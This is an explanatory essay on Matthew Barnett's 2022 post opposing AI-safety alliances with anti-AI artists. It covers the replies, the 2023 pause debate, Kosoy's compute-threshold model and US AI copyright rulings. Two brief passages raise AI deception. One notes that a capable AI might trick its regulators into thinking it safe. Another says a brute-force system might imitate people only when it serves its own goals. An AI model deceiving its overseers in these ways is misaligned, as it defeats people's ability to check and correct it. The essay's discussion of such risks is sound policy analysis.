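# Matthew Barnett's "Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites" and the debate over AI-safety alliances

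## What the post argues and what prompted it

Matthew Barnett posted the essay *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum on 26 December 2022. AI-safety advocates fear that advanced systems could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Many artists and workers oppose AI for a different reason, its effects on jobs, art or ways of life. Barnett calls them neo-luddites, after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, though some of them reject the label. He argues that in most circumstances safety advocates should not support the artists' policies as a way to slow AI down.

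"Aligning" in the title means joining forces. In the rest of the debate, "alignment" is a technical term for making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

Barnett is a former researcher at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. In April 2025 he launched the startup Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil to enable the full automation of the economy, according to their announcement, *Mechanize, Inc.* (2025). In later comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett has called accelerating AI morally acceptable if it is accompanied by adequate safety measures, because the benefit to people now alive seems clearer to him than the long-run case for delay.

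### Alexander and the fossil fuel comparison

By 2022 some AI-safety advocates were openly asking why they didn't try to slow the technology down. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, said it was the question he heard most often about AI safety, and he addressed it on 8 August in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* He compared the AI field to a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one profession, whose members went to the same parties and swapped jobs. Two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, which were also the two biggest developers of capabilities (what AI systems can do, as distinct from how safe they are). Safety advocates had also helped to found the leading companies. A group of OpenAI safety researchers left to start Anthropic as a more cautious rival, and by Alexander's account most of its $580 million in funding came from people convinced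 by the safety pitch.

Alexander also gave reasons against copying environmentalists and treating AI companies as opponents. He thought a shaming campaign would most affect the firms whose staff listened to safety arguments, which at the time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies just behind them, such as Facebook, whose leaders dismissed the danger. Government regulation could bind Facebook too, but not China. He illustrated the choice with invented dates, asking whether readers would rather have OpenAI reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He admitted that the answer depends heavily on the gaps between the dates. If the choice were between 2030 and 2060, thirty extra years of alignment research might justify accepting a less careful developer.

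He also worried about losing goodwill. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. Academic AI researchers were neutral or mildly friendly towards safety work, and a campaign against their field might lead them to see the campaigners the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He judged the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim".

But the essay also raises, almost in passing, the idea that Barnett would argue against four months later. Alexander suggested that safety advocates might ally with organised labour, anti-tech conservatives, civil libertarians and campaigners for algorithmic fairness to slow AI. He noted that AI systems need enormous amounts of training data and that privacy advocates were already questioning who owns it, so rules on data ownership could slow research without directly attacking the companies. As a libertarian he disliked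 this approach, but he was willing to accept it. In his view, European restrictions on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries, and an advocate of delay might settle for similarly burdensome rules, even if they were bad ones.

A reply on LessWrong, also titled *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, offered a further explanation for the friendliness between safety researchers and capabilities researchers. Both groups mostly want the same future, a technological utopia, and expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do whatever people can do) to deliver it. They disagree about how hard alignment will be. On this view, safety researchers resemble environmentalists who work on scrubbing coal smoke and preventing pipeline spills, and have little in common with those who want to leave the oil in the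 ground. This seems true of much of Barnett's audience, and it helps explain why an alliance with people who dislike the technology itself was a matter for debate.

### The protest on ArtStation

In early December 2022, AI-generated images began to appear on the homepage of ArtStation, a site where artists in film and video games show their portfolios to employers. PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022) describes it as one of the most important portfolio sites for professionals. On Tuesday 13 December, users started to fill the site with one picture, a large red "no" sign over the letters "AI". Vice's *Artists Are Revolting Against AI Art on ArtStation* (2022) traced the protest to the illustrator Nicholas Kole, who had seen a colleague post the picture and wanted to keep it trending. Within a week, users had uploaded it thousands of times, according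 to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*.

ArtStation replied the next day that its guidelines did not forbid AI images and that it did not want to become a gatekeeper that stifled AI research. Some protesters wanted AI images banned, while others would have accepted labels. The protesters were also angry that developers had trained image generators on their work without asking. At this point, the dispute was over one website's rules and could not have affected AI development at large.

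That month the Concept Art Association, which represents artists working in entertainment, began raising money to seek changes in the law. Its fundraiser, *Protecting Artists from AI Technologies*, had a target of $270,000, including $187,500 for a full-time lobbyist in Washington for a year. The organisers wrote that they were "not anti-tech". Their central demand was that models specialising in images, audio, film or people's likenesses be trained only on public-domain works or stock that the developer had bought. Artists could opt in, in return for a fee and royalties, and companies would have to remove everyone else's work from existing models. The association also wanted governments to limit how much of the creative workforce AI could replace and to hold Stability AI accountable for releasing open models without protections for the public.

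For someone worried about extinction, these demands are of mixed value. Royalties on generated pictures would do nothing about the risk. Accountability for releasing powerful models without safeguards is closer to what a safety advocate might propose. The restriction on training data matters most for Barnett's argument, but the association requested it only for generators of pictures, sound and film, not for systems that learn from ordinary text.

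The association received $285,560 and gained considerable access to lawmakers. In autumn 2023, it reported that its lobbyist had met with many congressional offices and that its board member Karla Ortiz had testified before the Senate's subcommittee on intellectual property. Senator Chuck Schumer's framework for AI legislation included a line about copyright and creators. Representative Ted Lieu's office, while drafting a bill to set up an AI commission, adopted the association's suggestions that no industry should dominate the seats and that creators should have a place. This was fast progress for a first year, but the association's list of achievements does not include any change in copyright law.

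### Grace's answer to Alexander

On 22 December 2022, while the protest was still running, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a long reply to the reluctance that Alexander had described. She summarized his reasons in three points: the careful people would lose an arms race, coordinating the whole world is extremely hard, and agitating for slower progress would betray friends at the AI companies.

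She was bothered most by a double standard. People who had spent a decade and a half trying to design a benevolent superintelligence would say it was too ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. She did not claim to know that slowing down was right, but she thought the first guess should be a strong "probably", and that nobody should dismiss so large a family of options without thinking about it.

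She counted three things as slowing down dangerous AI: slower progress across the board, as would follow a fall in funding; a shift of people and money from riskier work to safer work; and a halt to particular kinds of work until researchers could be confident of their safety. The second is close to what Barnett would recommend, and a reader could easily overestimate how far apart the two essays are.

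In much of the essay, Grace tries to show that restraint over technology is ordinary. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed half a million people a year worldwide. Concerns about safety or ethics have also slowed nuclear energy, geoengineering and genetic research. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though it might make a country more competitive and, as far as Grace knew, governments had not explicitly agreed to abstain. This bears on Alexander's worry about China, because it suggests that rivals sometimes hold back without a treaty. I think it is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because no government has yet seen cloning as a route to military or economic dominance, and several see AI that way.

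Grace also complained of a habit of treating every force as either zero or infinite, so that a regulation seems worthless unless it stops every dangerous project. Her point favours imperfect laws, because a partial obstacle still causes some delay. She listed eleven ordinary ways to slow AI, including talking researchers and funders out of the work, publishing fewer results and reducing the supply of computing power. But none of the eleven restricts training data or mentions artists or unions.

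### Barnett's argument

Barnett posted four days after Grace and said he was sympathetic to many of her arguments. He was answering some unnamed friends who liked the artists' cause no more than he did, but thought it worth helping because new limits on AI would slow capabilities and leave more time to solve alignment.

Barnett sympathises with artists who will lose income, but he thinks nearly free, personalised entertainment would be very valuable, and he expects most LessWrong readers to agree that protecting incomes does not justify giving it up. His later claims about extinction do not depend on this view, so a reader who sided with the artists could still accept them.

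His friends' reasoning works if AI progress has a single speed that every restriction lowers. Barnett grants that almost any restriction might then be worth supporting. He thinks a better model has several inputs, chiefly compute (the processing power used in training), data (the text, images and other material a system learns from) and algorithms (the methods that turn compute and data into abilities). A law restricting one input does not stop progress in the others. If Congress made recent books and pictures unavailable for training, chipmakers would still make faster chips and researchers would still find better methods.

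One danger is an overhang, unused potential that builds up during a restriction and allows a sudden jump when it ends. If the law on books and pictures were repealed after ten years, developers could apply a decade of improvements in chips and methods to all the forbidden material at once. Capabilities might then jump, leaving little time to test the results. Barnett thinks this would very probably raise the total risk, but he says it is not his main reason for caution.

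His main reason is that the laws artists want are poorly targeted. The inputs available to developers affect what kind of AI they build as well as how soon, and some kinds are easier to align than others. He gives no example, but developers short of human writing might, for instance, rely more on trial and error, while those short of chips might build smaller systems. A sensible policy would therefore aim at differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of changing the speed of all technology. Artists did not draw up their demands with that goal in mind, so if their laws slowed the dangerous parts of AI and spared the useful parts, it would be by coincidence.

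This is a good reason to examine the artists' policies before supporting them, but a much weaker reason to expect the policies to be harmful. People with different motives often want the same law, and the motive behind a law does not determine its effects, so each demand has to be judged separately, as several commenters told Barnett. He does not rank the possible restrictions or say whether a shortage of data would make AI easier or harder to align than a shortage of compute would. For that he needs two further claims, about how long laws last and how valuable data is.

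Barnett argues that a poor law may lock in, meaning that the law and the agency enforcing it tend to persist even after a better arrangement is known. If advocates help pass a copyright regime now and later discover that limits on compute would have worked far better, they may find the existing regime very hard to replace. Barnett infers that "better than nothing" is the wrong test unless this is literally the only chance to regulate AI, and that advocates should instead compare a law with the better one that might have come later. He extended this worry to pauses in training powerful AI in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), and the dispute about lock-in continued after that.

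Barnett does not mention that lock-in makes an overhang less likely. Delayed progress can arrive all at once only if the restriction is lifted, and a restriction that Congress can easily repeal has not locked in. An opponent of the artists' laws can fear either outcome, but should not add the two risks together as if the same law would cause both.

Barnett argues that restricting training data could make alignment harder. He imagines Congress overhauling copyright so that commercial developers may train only on very permissively licensed material, such as works in the public domain. Talking to the resulting AI might feel like talking to a person from more than 95 years ago, because the copyrights on works that old have expired. More seriously, an organisation can usually get the data it wants for alignment work today unless the data is private, but it might not be able to under strict rules.

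Barnett compares a neural network's architecture to marble and data to the sculptor. A given architecture could become any of a vast number of programs, and training on data selects one. Forbidding some of the data rules out some of those programs, perhaps including well-behaved ones. He admits that nobody yet knows which data will matter, so he is arguing for keeping options open, not making a prediction about any particular dataset. His argument also assumes a much broader law than the Concept Art Association was requesting. Studying an image generator trained only on old paintings would teach us little about the values of a system trained on the modern internet. The example supports his argument only if rules for images spread to text, or if Congress rewrites copyright for all kinds of models at once.

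Honesty is a minor part of Barnett's argument. He says that campaigning for the artists' policies while caring about something else is "possibly" a little dishonest, then turns to what he calls separate, purely consequentialist grounds. He does say it would be more transparent to ask for regulation because AI might cause human extinction. He also expects that strategy to work better, since extinction is a natural thing to care about and the danger will become more salient as AI advances. He does not base his case on the credibility safety advocates would lose if the public found them out. His main objection would therefore still apply if every member of an alliance stated its real reasons.

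### How far the objection reaches

Barnett objects to advocates working for the artists' particular policies, but not to their telling the artists, "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason". In the comments, David Manheim complained that the post discouraged cooperation without giving concrete criteria for when cooperation is bad. Barnett accepted that he had been a bit vague and gave one example, saying he would not fund the artists' lobbying group. He added that he was not asking anyone to refuse to work with people he might call neo-luddites, and that he had changed the title back to "Slightly against" to show his mixed feelings.

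Barnett's larger concession is that if very powerful AI is less than five years away, there may be little left to do except side with vaguely friendly groups and help them pass badly designed laws, which he calls "desperate, but sensible". This exception follows from the rest of his reasoning, because waiting for a better law makes sense only if there will be another chance to pass one, and the harm from lock-in takes years to build up. Two people who accept his whole argument can therefore still disagree about an alliance because they expect powerful AI at different times.

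Barnett was "a bit more optimistic" about the time remaining. He allowed five years, which end in December 2027. On 16 March 2023, less than twelve weeks after the post appeared, he published *Conceding a short timelines bet early*.

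## The case for an alliance, and whether bad laws last

Readers who disagreed with Barnett thought an alliance, meaning political cooperation between groups that want to restrict AI for different reasons, could be worthwhile even if powerful AI were decades away. Few of them argued about when it would arrive. Several also thought he had misunderstood what allies would ask of one another.

### Working together on shared aims

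In the LessWrong comments on *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, Stephen Casper, who posts as scasper, called the argument a straw man. Barnett had argued against adopting the artists' programme or putting them in charge, and Casper knew of nobody who wanted to do either. He also thought Barnett had picked a minor grievance, the copying of artistic styles, when the worst harm from image generators was likely to come from fake pictures of real people, made without their consent for harassment and blackmail.

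Lauro Langosco agreed that safety advocates would be wrong to adopt whatever other groups proposed, but he thought this unlikely. In a successful alliance, he argued, the groups would look for shared interests and campaign specifically for those. He wasn't sure an alliance would work, but he believed it was worth trying.

Casper was too quick to say that nobody held the view Barnett attacked. In the same thread, the commenter Dzoldzaya wrote that safety advocates should endorse any proposal that is "better than nothing" after accounting for the chance that it leads to a worse regime. This is close to what Barnett says his friends believed. However, most of Barnett's objections do not apply to Langosco's narrower kind of alliance.

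Dzoldzaya's reason was that a small group almost certainly can't choose which regulations a government adopts. With luck and hard work, it can take part in the negotiations, where it has to bargain with interest groups that want other things. Dzoldzaya expected unemployed creative workers to outnumber safety advocates, but thought the advocates could be more professional and might win over some influential artists. Someone who has lost a livelihood to AI may find it easier to see AI as a threat to everybody. The need to bargain is a good reason to compare a bill with others that could pass rather than with an ideal one. But even a small group decides where to spend its money and time, so it can decline to help with a particular bill.

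In the replies to *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Minh Nguyen objected that Barnett had predicted the artists' answer without asking them. Nguyen, who had organised climate protests, suggested taking a sound policy to the artists' groups, explaining how it would solve their problem and working with whoever agreed, even if half of them refused. Nguyen also expected opposition to AI to grow whatever safety advocates did. If the artists were as unreasonable as Barnett feared, they would get bad laws passed anyway, without input from people worried about extinction. Nguyen had seen something similar in the climate movement, where scientists with solutions failed to engage the public and activists took up poorly informed demands.

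The Concept Art Association's first year supports half of this. The artists quickly gained access to lawmakers, but there was no sign yet of the bad laws.

Another LessWrong commenter, c.trout, embraced the label "luddite" in some senses and thought Barnett had misread the artists' demands. c.trout had not heard visual artists call for a complete ban on training with copyrighted work. c.trout said the artists wanted developers to ask permission, pay, or both, and to treat visual artists as well as they treated musicians, whose industry has long enforced its copyrights more aggressively. c.trout also doubted that nearly free entertainment was as valuable as Barnett claimed and wanted the democratic process to settle the question.

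If c.trout is right, the artists are easier to bargain with but less useful to anyone who wants to delay AI. Companies can ask artists for consent and pay them, and an artist who earns a royalty on every generated picture gains when more pictures are sold.

John Maxwell, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, saw a safety benefit in paying artists. He proposed that companies pay a licence fee to any artist who signed up and whose work was in their training data, and he favoured the same approach for language models. He argued that fees would reduce profits and so weaken the incentive to push AI forward. He preferred fees to outright restrictions, which he feared would drive development towards open-source projects that are harder to control, and Barnett agreed that this was a danger. Barnett told another reader that people harmed by a beneficial innovation should in theory be compensated,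 but he saw no satisfactory way to make the rules fair and hard to abuse.

Remmelt, commenting a month later, questioned whether anyone could make artificial general intelligence safe. If nobody can, Remmelt argued, debating which data might help alignment is a distraction, and safety advocates should act with everyone else harmed by the companies' expansion. Remmelt also complained that Barnett treated the technology as inevitable and had made no visible effort to listen to the people he was criticising. If alignment is impossible, the point about data follows, but Barnett's objection about lock-in still stands. Someone who believes alignment is impossible needs AI development to stop, and so has even more reason to worry that a weak law passed now will make a strong one harder to pass later.

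Some readers opposed slowing AI by any means. One of them quoted the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who worried that a public campaign to limit computing power might lead to rules that bind only the companies that admit to building general intelligence and employ safety teams. Shah's concern was that firms claiming to make just powerful tools might avoid the limits. An alliance with artists would neither cause nor solve this problem.

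David Manheim complained that Barnett gave no criteria for when cooperation is wrong. He thought a rule such as "don't ally with X on topic Y" was too abstract to guide a real decision, and that even "block progress in data" or "block progress in compute" was too vague. He feared that the post would stigmatize collaboration and push people who work on policy away from the AI-safety community. Barnett replied that he wanted people to be careful about collaborating, not to stop. He gave one example, that donating to the artists' lobbying group wasn't effective, and Manheim agreed with it.

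The commenter Jsevillamol came closest to supplying what Manheim wanted, by listing the measures that opponents of AI art were likely to support and judging each one. To Jsevillamol, compulsory labels on AI-made content seemed slightly good for safety. Jsevillamol was undecided about removing copyright protection from AI-generated images, requiring artists' consent for training, and pressing social media companies to show AI content to fewer people. Barnett's reasoning suggests judging each measure by whether safety advocates would want it if no artist had proposed it, and by how hard it would be to undo. Labels do fairly well on both tests. How much the second test matters depends on how long bad laws last.

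### Whether one law makes the next easier

Maxwell saw no good argument that a poor AI law would be hard to change. He expected the opposite, because a coalition that has passed one regulation is better placed to pass another. He also thought that a randomly chosen AI regulation had about a 50% chance of improving on current law, since nobody had designed current law with alignment in mind.

Barnett rejected the 50% figure. He wrote that existing law is the result of thousands of years of experiment in the face of new technologies and threats, and that a random change would be a coin toss only if AI were unlike anything people had met before. Maxwell answered that any bill the artists could get through a legislature would be a more recent product of the same long experiment. He added that if AI turns out to be transformative, it is unlike earlier risks, and if it doesn't, the regulations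 matter much less.

Even if Maxwell's figure is right, it does little to support his case. A law that is as likely to do harm as good is worth campaigning for only if the possible gains outweigh the possible losses, and neither writer estimated how large those would be.

Barnett accepted that passing one law makes similar laws easier to pass, but denied that it makes it easier to switch to a different kind of regulation. If public anger about jobs led a government to set up an office for AI risks and staff it with people who care only about employment, he argued, replacing them later with people who care about extinction would be much harder than hiring the right people at the start. Maxwell replied that if safety advocates took part in the campaign, some of them might be among the office's first staff and might convert some of their colleagues. He accused Barnett of rejecting a good option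 because it wasn't perfect. He added that the artists might well win even if safety advocates opposed them, and that later political momentum might be worse.

Barnett's example supports Maxwell's argument more than his own. If an agency's first staff shape it for decades, and the agency will be created anyway, safety advocates have a strong reason to join the coalition that chooses those staff. Barnett's advice to stay out is right when the law would fail without the advocates' help, because then their support would create the entrenched agency. So safety advocates have to judge whether each bill would pass without them.

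The example also fits copyright poorly. Copyright owners mostly enforce their rights by suing, so a rule about training data need not create an agency with staff to replace. It could still create businesses that earn money from licences and would lobby to keep the rule. Court rulings can also affect later cases, and Casper expected that law made for image generators could serve as a precedent for other kinds of AI. He counted this in favour of the artists' laws, since a restriction on image generators might later slow more dangerous AI.

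### The debate on pausing AI

In September 2023, the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* returned to the question of how long restrictions last, with a collection of posts about halting the training of AI systems above some level of power. An open letter that March had asked for a six-month halt. Barnett said he was quite uncertain about a brief pause and wrote instead about a permanent one.

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett divided past moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that became law. Scientists voluntarily halted recombinant DNA research in 1974 but soon resumed it. The 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, was also short. But a 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty in 1963, and Barnett could not tell whether governments would ever lift their bans on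 human cloning and heritable gene editing. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close every plant. A government can also stop an industry from growing without banning it. Building a nuclear plant is legal in the United States, but capacity has been almost flat since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding requirements.

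Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of something similar for AI, meaning legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date.

He had three reasons to expect a temporary pause to drag on. Nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe, so a pause that ends only on proof might not end for decades. Chips would also improve during the pause, and governments might be afraid to lift it if they foresaw a sudden jump in capabilities. In his 2022 post, he treated overhang and lock-in as separate dangers that tended to exclude each other, but here fear of an overhang helps to cause lock-in. Finally, people with other motives, such as protecting jobs, might take over the pause and keep it going. He had worried about allies before, and here the concern is that those who help to pass a restriction also get a say in when it ends.

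Barnett's examples show that restrictions often last longer than announced, but they are weaker evidence of lock-in, which requires a law to survive after people know of a better arrangement. Many people still want the bans on cloning and on nuclear tests above ground. Manheim drew this distinction after the debate, saying Barnett had mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but not that a policy everyone agreed was irrelevant would stay in force indefinitely. American nuclear regulation is Barnett's best case, since it has lasted even though many people think it far too strict. But there the regulators were too cautious about the same danger they were meant to prevent. Barnett originally feared that a law passed for one purpose, such as protecting incomes, would block a later law about safety, and none of his examples shows this happening.

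Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) reviewed the debate that October and treated overcautious regulators as a possible advantage. Regulation, he wrote, fails predictably, by preventing good things along with bad ones. His first example was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The United States has built hardly any new nuclear plants since creating it in 1975. He added that the country had had no major nuclear accident since then, which overlooks the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. San Francisco's officials likewise prevent most bad housing by approving almost no housing at all. This kind of regulation is depressing if the worst one expects from AI is extra spam, but someone who fears that AI will destroy the world might accept it. Alexander noted one large exception, that a sufficiently capable AI might trick its regulators into thinking it was safe.

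He distinguished several kinds of pause. He saw little value in a simple six-month halt, which nobody in the debate defended, because hardware would keep improving, careful companies would lose their lead, and the world would be back where it started. A "surgical" pause would come just before AI became dangerous, when researchers had the most useful systems to study, and would last as long as the leading developers could stop without losing their lead. If China were two years behind, the West could stop for slightly less than two years. A "regulatory" pause, which Manheim favoured, would last until governments had set up an agency to examine the most powerful new models, much as the Food and Drug Administration examines drugs. A total stop would last until researchers had solved alignment.

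Alexander was willing to consider a surgical or a regulatory pause. He wanted a strong pause if other countries joined, and otherwise a weaker one that would not let hostile countries get ahead. He didn't want to give up AI for good. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought a century without AI carried a more than 50% risk of catastrophe or serious decline from other causes.

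Alexander and Barnett disagreed most about what a long ban would require. Barnett argued that training would become so cheap that only something like a global police state could prevent it for more than a few decades. By one estimate of the brain's computing power, developers might eventually train a human-level system with about 10^24 calculations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Alexander replied that Californians had effectively banned building houses, and that a hundred years ago people would have said this was impossible without a "hypercompetent police state".

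Barnett replied by email that people in the 1920s had foreseen what zoning could lead to. In 1926 the Supreme Court upheld zoning as a valid use of state power, over the objections of plaintiffs who feared where it might lead. He also thought the comparison failed because a housing ban can work despite exceptions. In his view, a house built in Switzerland doesn't undermine California's rules, but an AI system trained there would defeat an American ban. Alexander conceded little, replying that it is legal for the United States to tax the middle class at 99%, but people would still be surprised if it did. He was still struck by how easily governments stop things just by making them annoying, and he thought a decades-long AI pause of that kind was more likely than a global police state.

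Jeffrey Heninger sided with Alexander on this point in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023). Almost no US nuclear plants started after 1978 were completed before 2023, because regulators made them uneconomic. This happened without the war or tyranny that someone in 1978 might have predicted, and the rest of the economy carried on. In answer to the Swiss example, Heninger argued that innovation in most industries depends on a few clusters of people and money that are hard to rebuild elsewhere, and that countries building reactors today still use designs from before 1970. He admitted that AI research is easier to do remotely and that finished software is easy to copy. His evidence covers pauses of about fifty years, and Barnett had already accepted that ordinary institutions might manage a pause that long.

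Barnett therefore won much of the argument about whether restrictions can last, but that somewhat weakens his conclusion. For someone who fears extinction, a clumsy rule that holds AI back for fifty years may be a success, unless it holds back the wrong part of AI or uses up the political will for a better rule. Barnett himself suggested compulsory liability insurance and licences for deploying powerful systems. A licensing office would entrench itself too, so his case depends on choosing the right rule rather than avoiding lasting ones.

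### The five-year exception

Barnett considered it excusable to help pass badly designed laws if very powerful AI would arrive within five years of his post, that is, by December 2027.

Barnett's own expectations were changing as he wrote. In April 2022, he and Besiroglu had offered, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, to bet money against a claim that extremely dangerous systems might be three to seven years away. Barnett conceded in March 2023 because he expected to lose, and Besiroglu conceded that December. The bet depended on milestones such as scores on mathematics tests, so their concessions did not mean that very powerful AI had arrived.

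The test depends on what "very powerful" means, which Barnett did not define in his post. *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), which he wrote earlier the same month, gives 2047 as his median date for transformative AI. He defined this by the first year in which world output grows by more than 30%, or by an event of similar importance. World output still grows by only a few percent a year, so the world is nowhere near meeting that standard.

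In 2023 he used a different standard, AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. Progress towards this has been much faster, and a system could meet the standard before companies used it widely.

The relevant standard for safety advocates is how dangerous AI is, and Barnett wrote in 2022 that AI could be general, highly competent and dangerous "well before" it transformed economic growth. One reader of that post expected regulation to delay the use of AI in workplaces much more than it delayed dangerous systems, so most of the economy might still not be automated when AI became able to cause a catastrophe. An advocate who shares that fear would have to apply the exception while growth still looked ordinary.

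Even with the exception, not every ally's law would be worth supporting. A law that takes three years to pass can't delay a system that arrives in two. The less time there is, the more an advocate should prefer measures that take effect quickly, whoever proposes them. The reasoning applies from any starting date, so for someone choosing allies in December 2026, the five years run to the end of 2031.

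## Whether limits on training data slow AI or make it harder to align

Barnett feared that the copyright limits artists wanted would deprive alignment researchers of material they need. This worry is more specific than his worry about lock-in, which applies to any badly chosen law, and it is easier to test. A shortage of data also holds back capabilities, so a safety advocate has to ask whether it would hold back alignment or capabilities more.

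In the LessWrong comments on *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, Stephen Casper asked for a concrete story in which Barnett's imagined law would hinder alignment researchers more than capabilities researchers. He doubted that Congress would pass such a law. He also pointed out that artists might support rules that hardly affect research, such as a duty to make a model "forget" certain content on request, which would burden only the company deploying the model.

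### What alignment researchers need

Quintin Pope came closest to explaining how limits on training data could make AI harder to align. He thought the best hopes for alignment begin with imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy human behaviour from examples. Language models learn to predict what people write, and this is the main way current models pick up human values. Pope argued that a model trained on a narrower range of human writing would copy those values less robustly and would probably miss their subtler parts. He also thought limiting the data might be unfair, because people whose work was excluded would have no influence on the values of the first transformative AI.

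Pope's mechanism is plausible, but the same writing also teaches a model facts and skills. To answer Casper, he would need to show that a model loses values faster than abilities as the supply of text shrinks. That could be true, since textbooks repeat the same facts many times and few discuss how to treat a friend, but he offered no evidence. Lauro Langosco thought the opposite more likely. He wrote that a strong restriction would clearly slow capabilities, while its effects on alignment were more speculative and probably weaker. He agreed that a ban on learning from users' conversations with chatbots might do harm, but the artists were not lobbying for one.

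Jaime Sevilla, who commented as Jsevillamol, doubted that much of the data useful for alignment was public. He expected the useful material to be scores and direct feedback on a model's behaviour, which copyright law would not take away.

Sevilla was also undecided about two of the artists' likely demands. Removing copyright from AI-generated images would make generators less profitable, but he found it odd to treat those images differently from human work. He expected an opt-in rule for training data to make training more troublesome, though it might also help developers. He wrote that hardly anyone was trying to sell carefully chosen training data because copyright in it was so hard to enforce. Better enforcement would give companies more reason to build large, high-quality datasets.

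In an early comparison, c.trout thought that the music industry's stricter copyright had probably made the music generator Dance Diffusion more of a hassle to build than the image generator Stable Diffusion. But c.trout wasn't sure that Dance Diffusion was any less aligned, or how anyone would measure that.

In the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, John Maxwell went further and argued that a shortage of training data might help alignment. He said the internet is only an arbitrary selection of what people could have written, and questioned why anyone would trust an alignment method on it if the method failed on public-domain text. Once a method worked on public-domain text, developers could add more data to improve performance. He accused OpenAI of adding data and computing power to ChatGPT until it seemed aligned, and he hoped that a shortage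 would force companies to find sounder methods. He admitted that this reasoning might fail for safety problems that appear only with large datasets.

Barnett replied that quantities matter. He leaned towards thinking, with little confidence, that losing 98% of the data would not decide whether alignment succeeded. He was much surer that arbitrary limits would not help. Maxwell's test is too strict for the kind of method Pope had in mind, because a method that learns from examples can be sound and still need a lot of them. But Barnett was also milder in his reply than in his post, since he thought the harm he was warning of would probably not happen.

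### Kosoy's three thresholds

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thought most restrictions on data and compute might well be good overall, but that a restriction could be too strict as well as too lax. Her model has three thresholds, each the combined amount of data and compute needed to build transformative AI in a particular way.

She believes today's algorithms lack some key ingredients of general intelligence. Training on a large enough scale might produce them anyway, much as evolution produced intelligent humans without being intelligent itself. This brute-force approach would be very expensive, and it would be dangerous because the resulting system could have its own goals and imitate people only when doing so served those goals. If researchers discovered the missing algorithms, they could build powerful AI with far fewer resources, as long as they didn't try to align it.

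An aligned system built with the same algorithms would need somewhat more. Safeguards use resources, and developers might have to avoid efficient components that they don't fully understand. Kosoy was unsure how much more it would need. Good theory should improve capabilities along with alignment. An AI able to transform the world should also be able to work out what people value, if it is motivated to.

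Suppose, with invented numbers, that unaligned AI built with the key algorithms needs 10 units of resources, aligned AI needs 30, and brute force needs 100. A government could then set its cap at various levels:

| Cap | Unaligned AI with the key algorithms (10) | Aligned AI (30) | AI by brute force (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 50 | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
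| 20 | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| 5 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

With a cap of 200, developers could build unaligned AI simply by scaling up what they do now. Kosoy's ideal is a cap like 50, which blocks this brute-force approach but still allows an aligned system. Even under that cap, a careless developer with the key algorithms could build unaligned AI, since that takes only 10. A cap of 20 is the worst, because the only powerful AI anyone could build would be unaligned.

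A cap of 5 prevents all three and gains time. But if the government then raises the cap by a few units a year, the cap will pass 10 well before it reaches 30. During the years in between, anyone who has found the key algorithms can build unaligned AI but not aligned AI. Raising the cap from 5 to 50 in one step would avoid those years, but it would also be the sudden release that Barnett feared when he wrote about overhang. To choose well between a gradual and a sudden increase, a government would need to know roughly where the thresholds were and whether researchers had a design for aligned AI ready.

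Kosoy guessed that brute force needs more resources than aligned AI. If she was wrong, and aligned AI needed 120 units in this example, any cap that allowed it would also allow brute force. She called her overall conclusion uncertain.

A copyright rule restricts which texts developers can train on but not how much compute they use, so it is hard to express as a single number. How much it constrains them depends on how much usable text they have left.

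### What US courts have decided

In the United States, the dispute is mainly about fair use, which sometimes lets people use copyrighted work without permission. Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that companies may train on books they bought legally, but not on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown that the training harmed the market for their books. Each decision depended on the evidence in that case, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains, so a suit with different facts could end differently.

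The authors in *Bartz* still had a strong claim over the pirated copies, and Anthropic settled. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), issued on 20 July, requires the company to pay $1.5 billion. Before legal costs, that is about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, or four times the usual minimum award of $750. The copyright owners gave up their claims over past copying, but they can still sue over what Anthropic's models produce and over anything the company does from 25 August 2025 onwards. Several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

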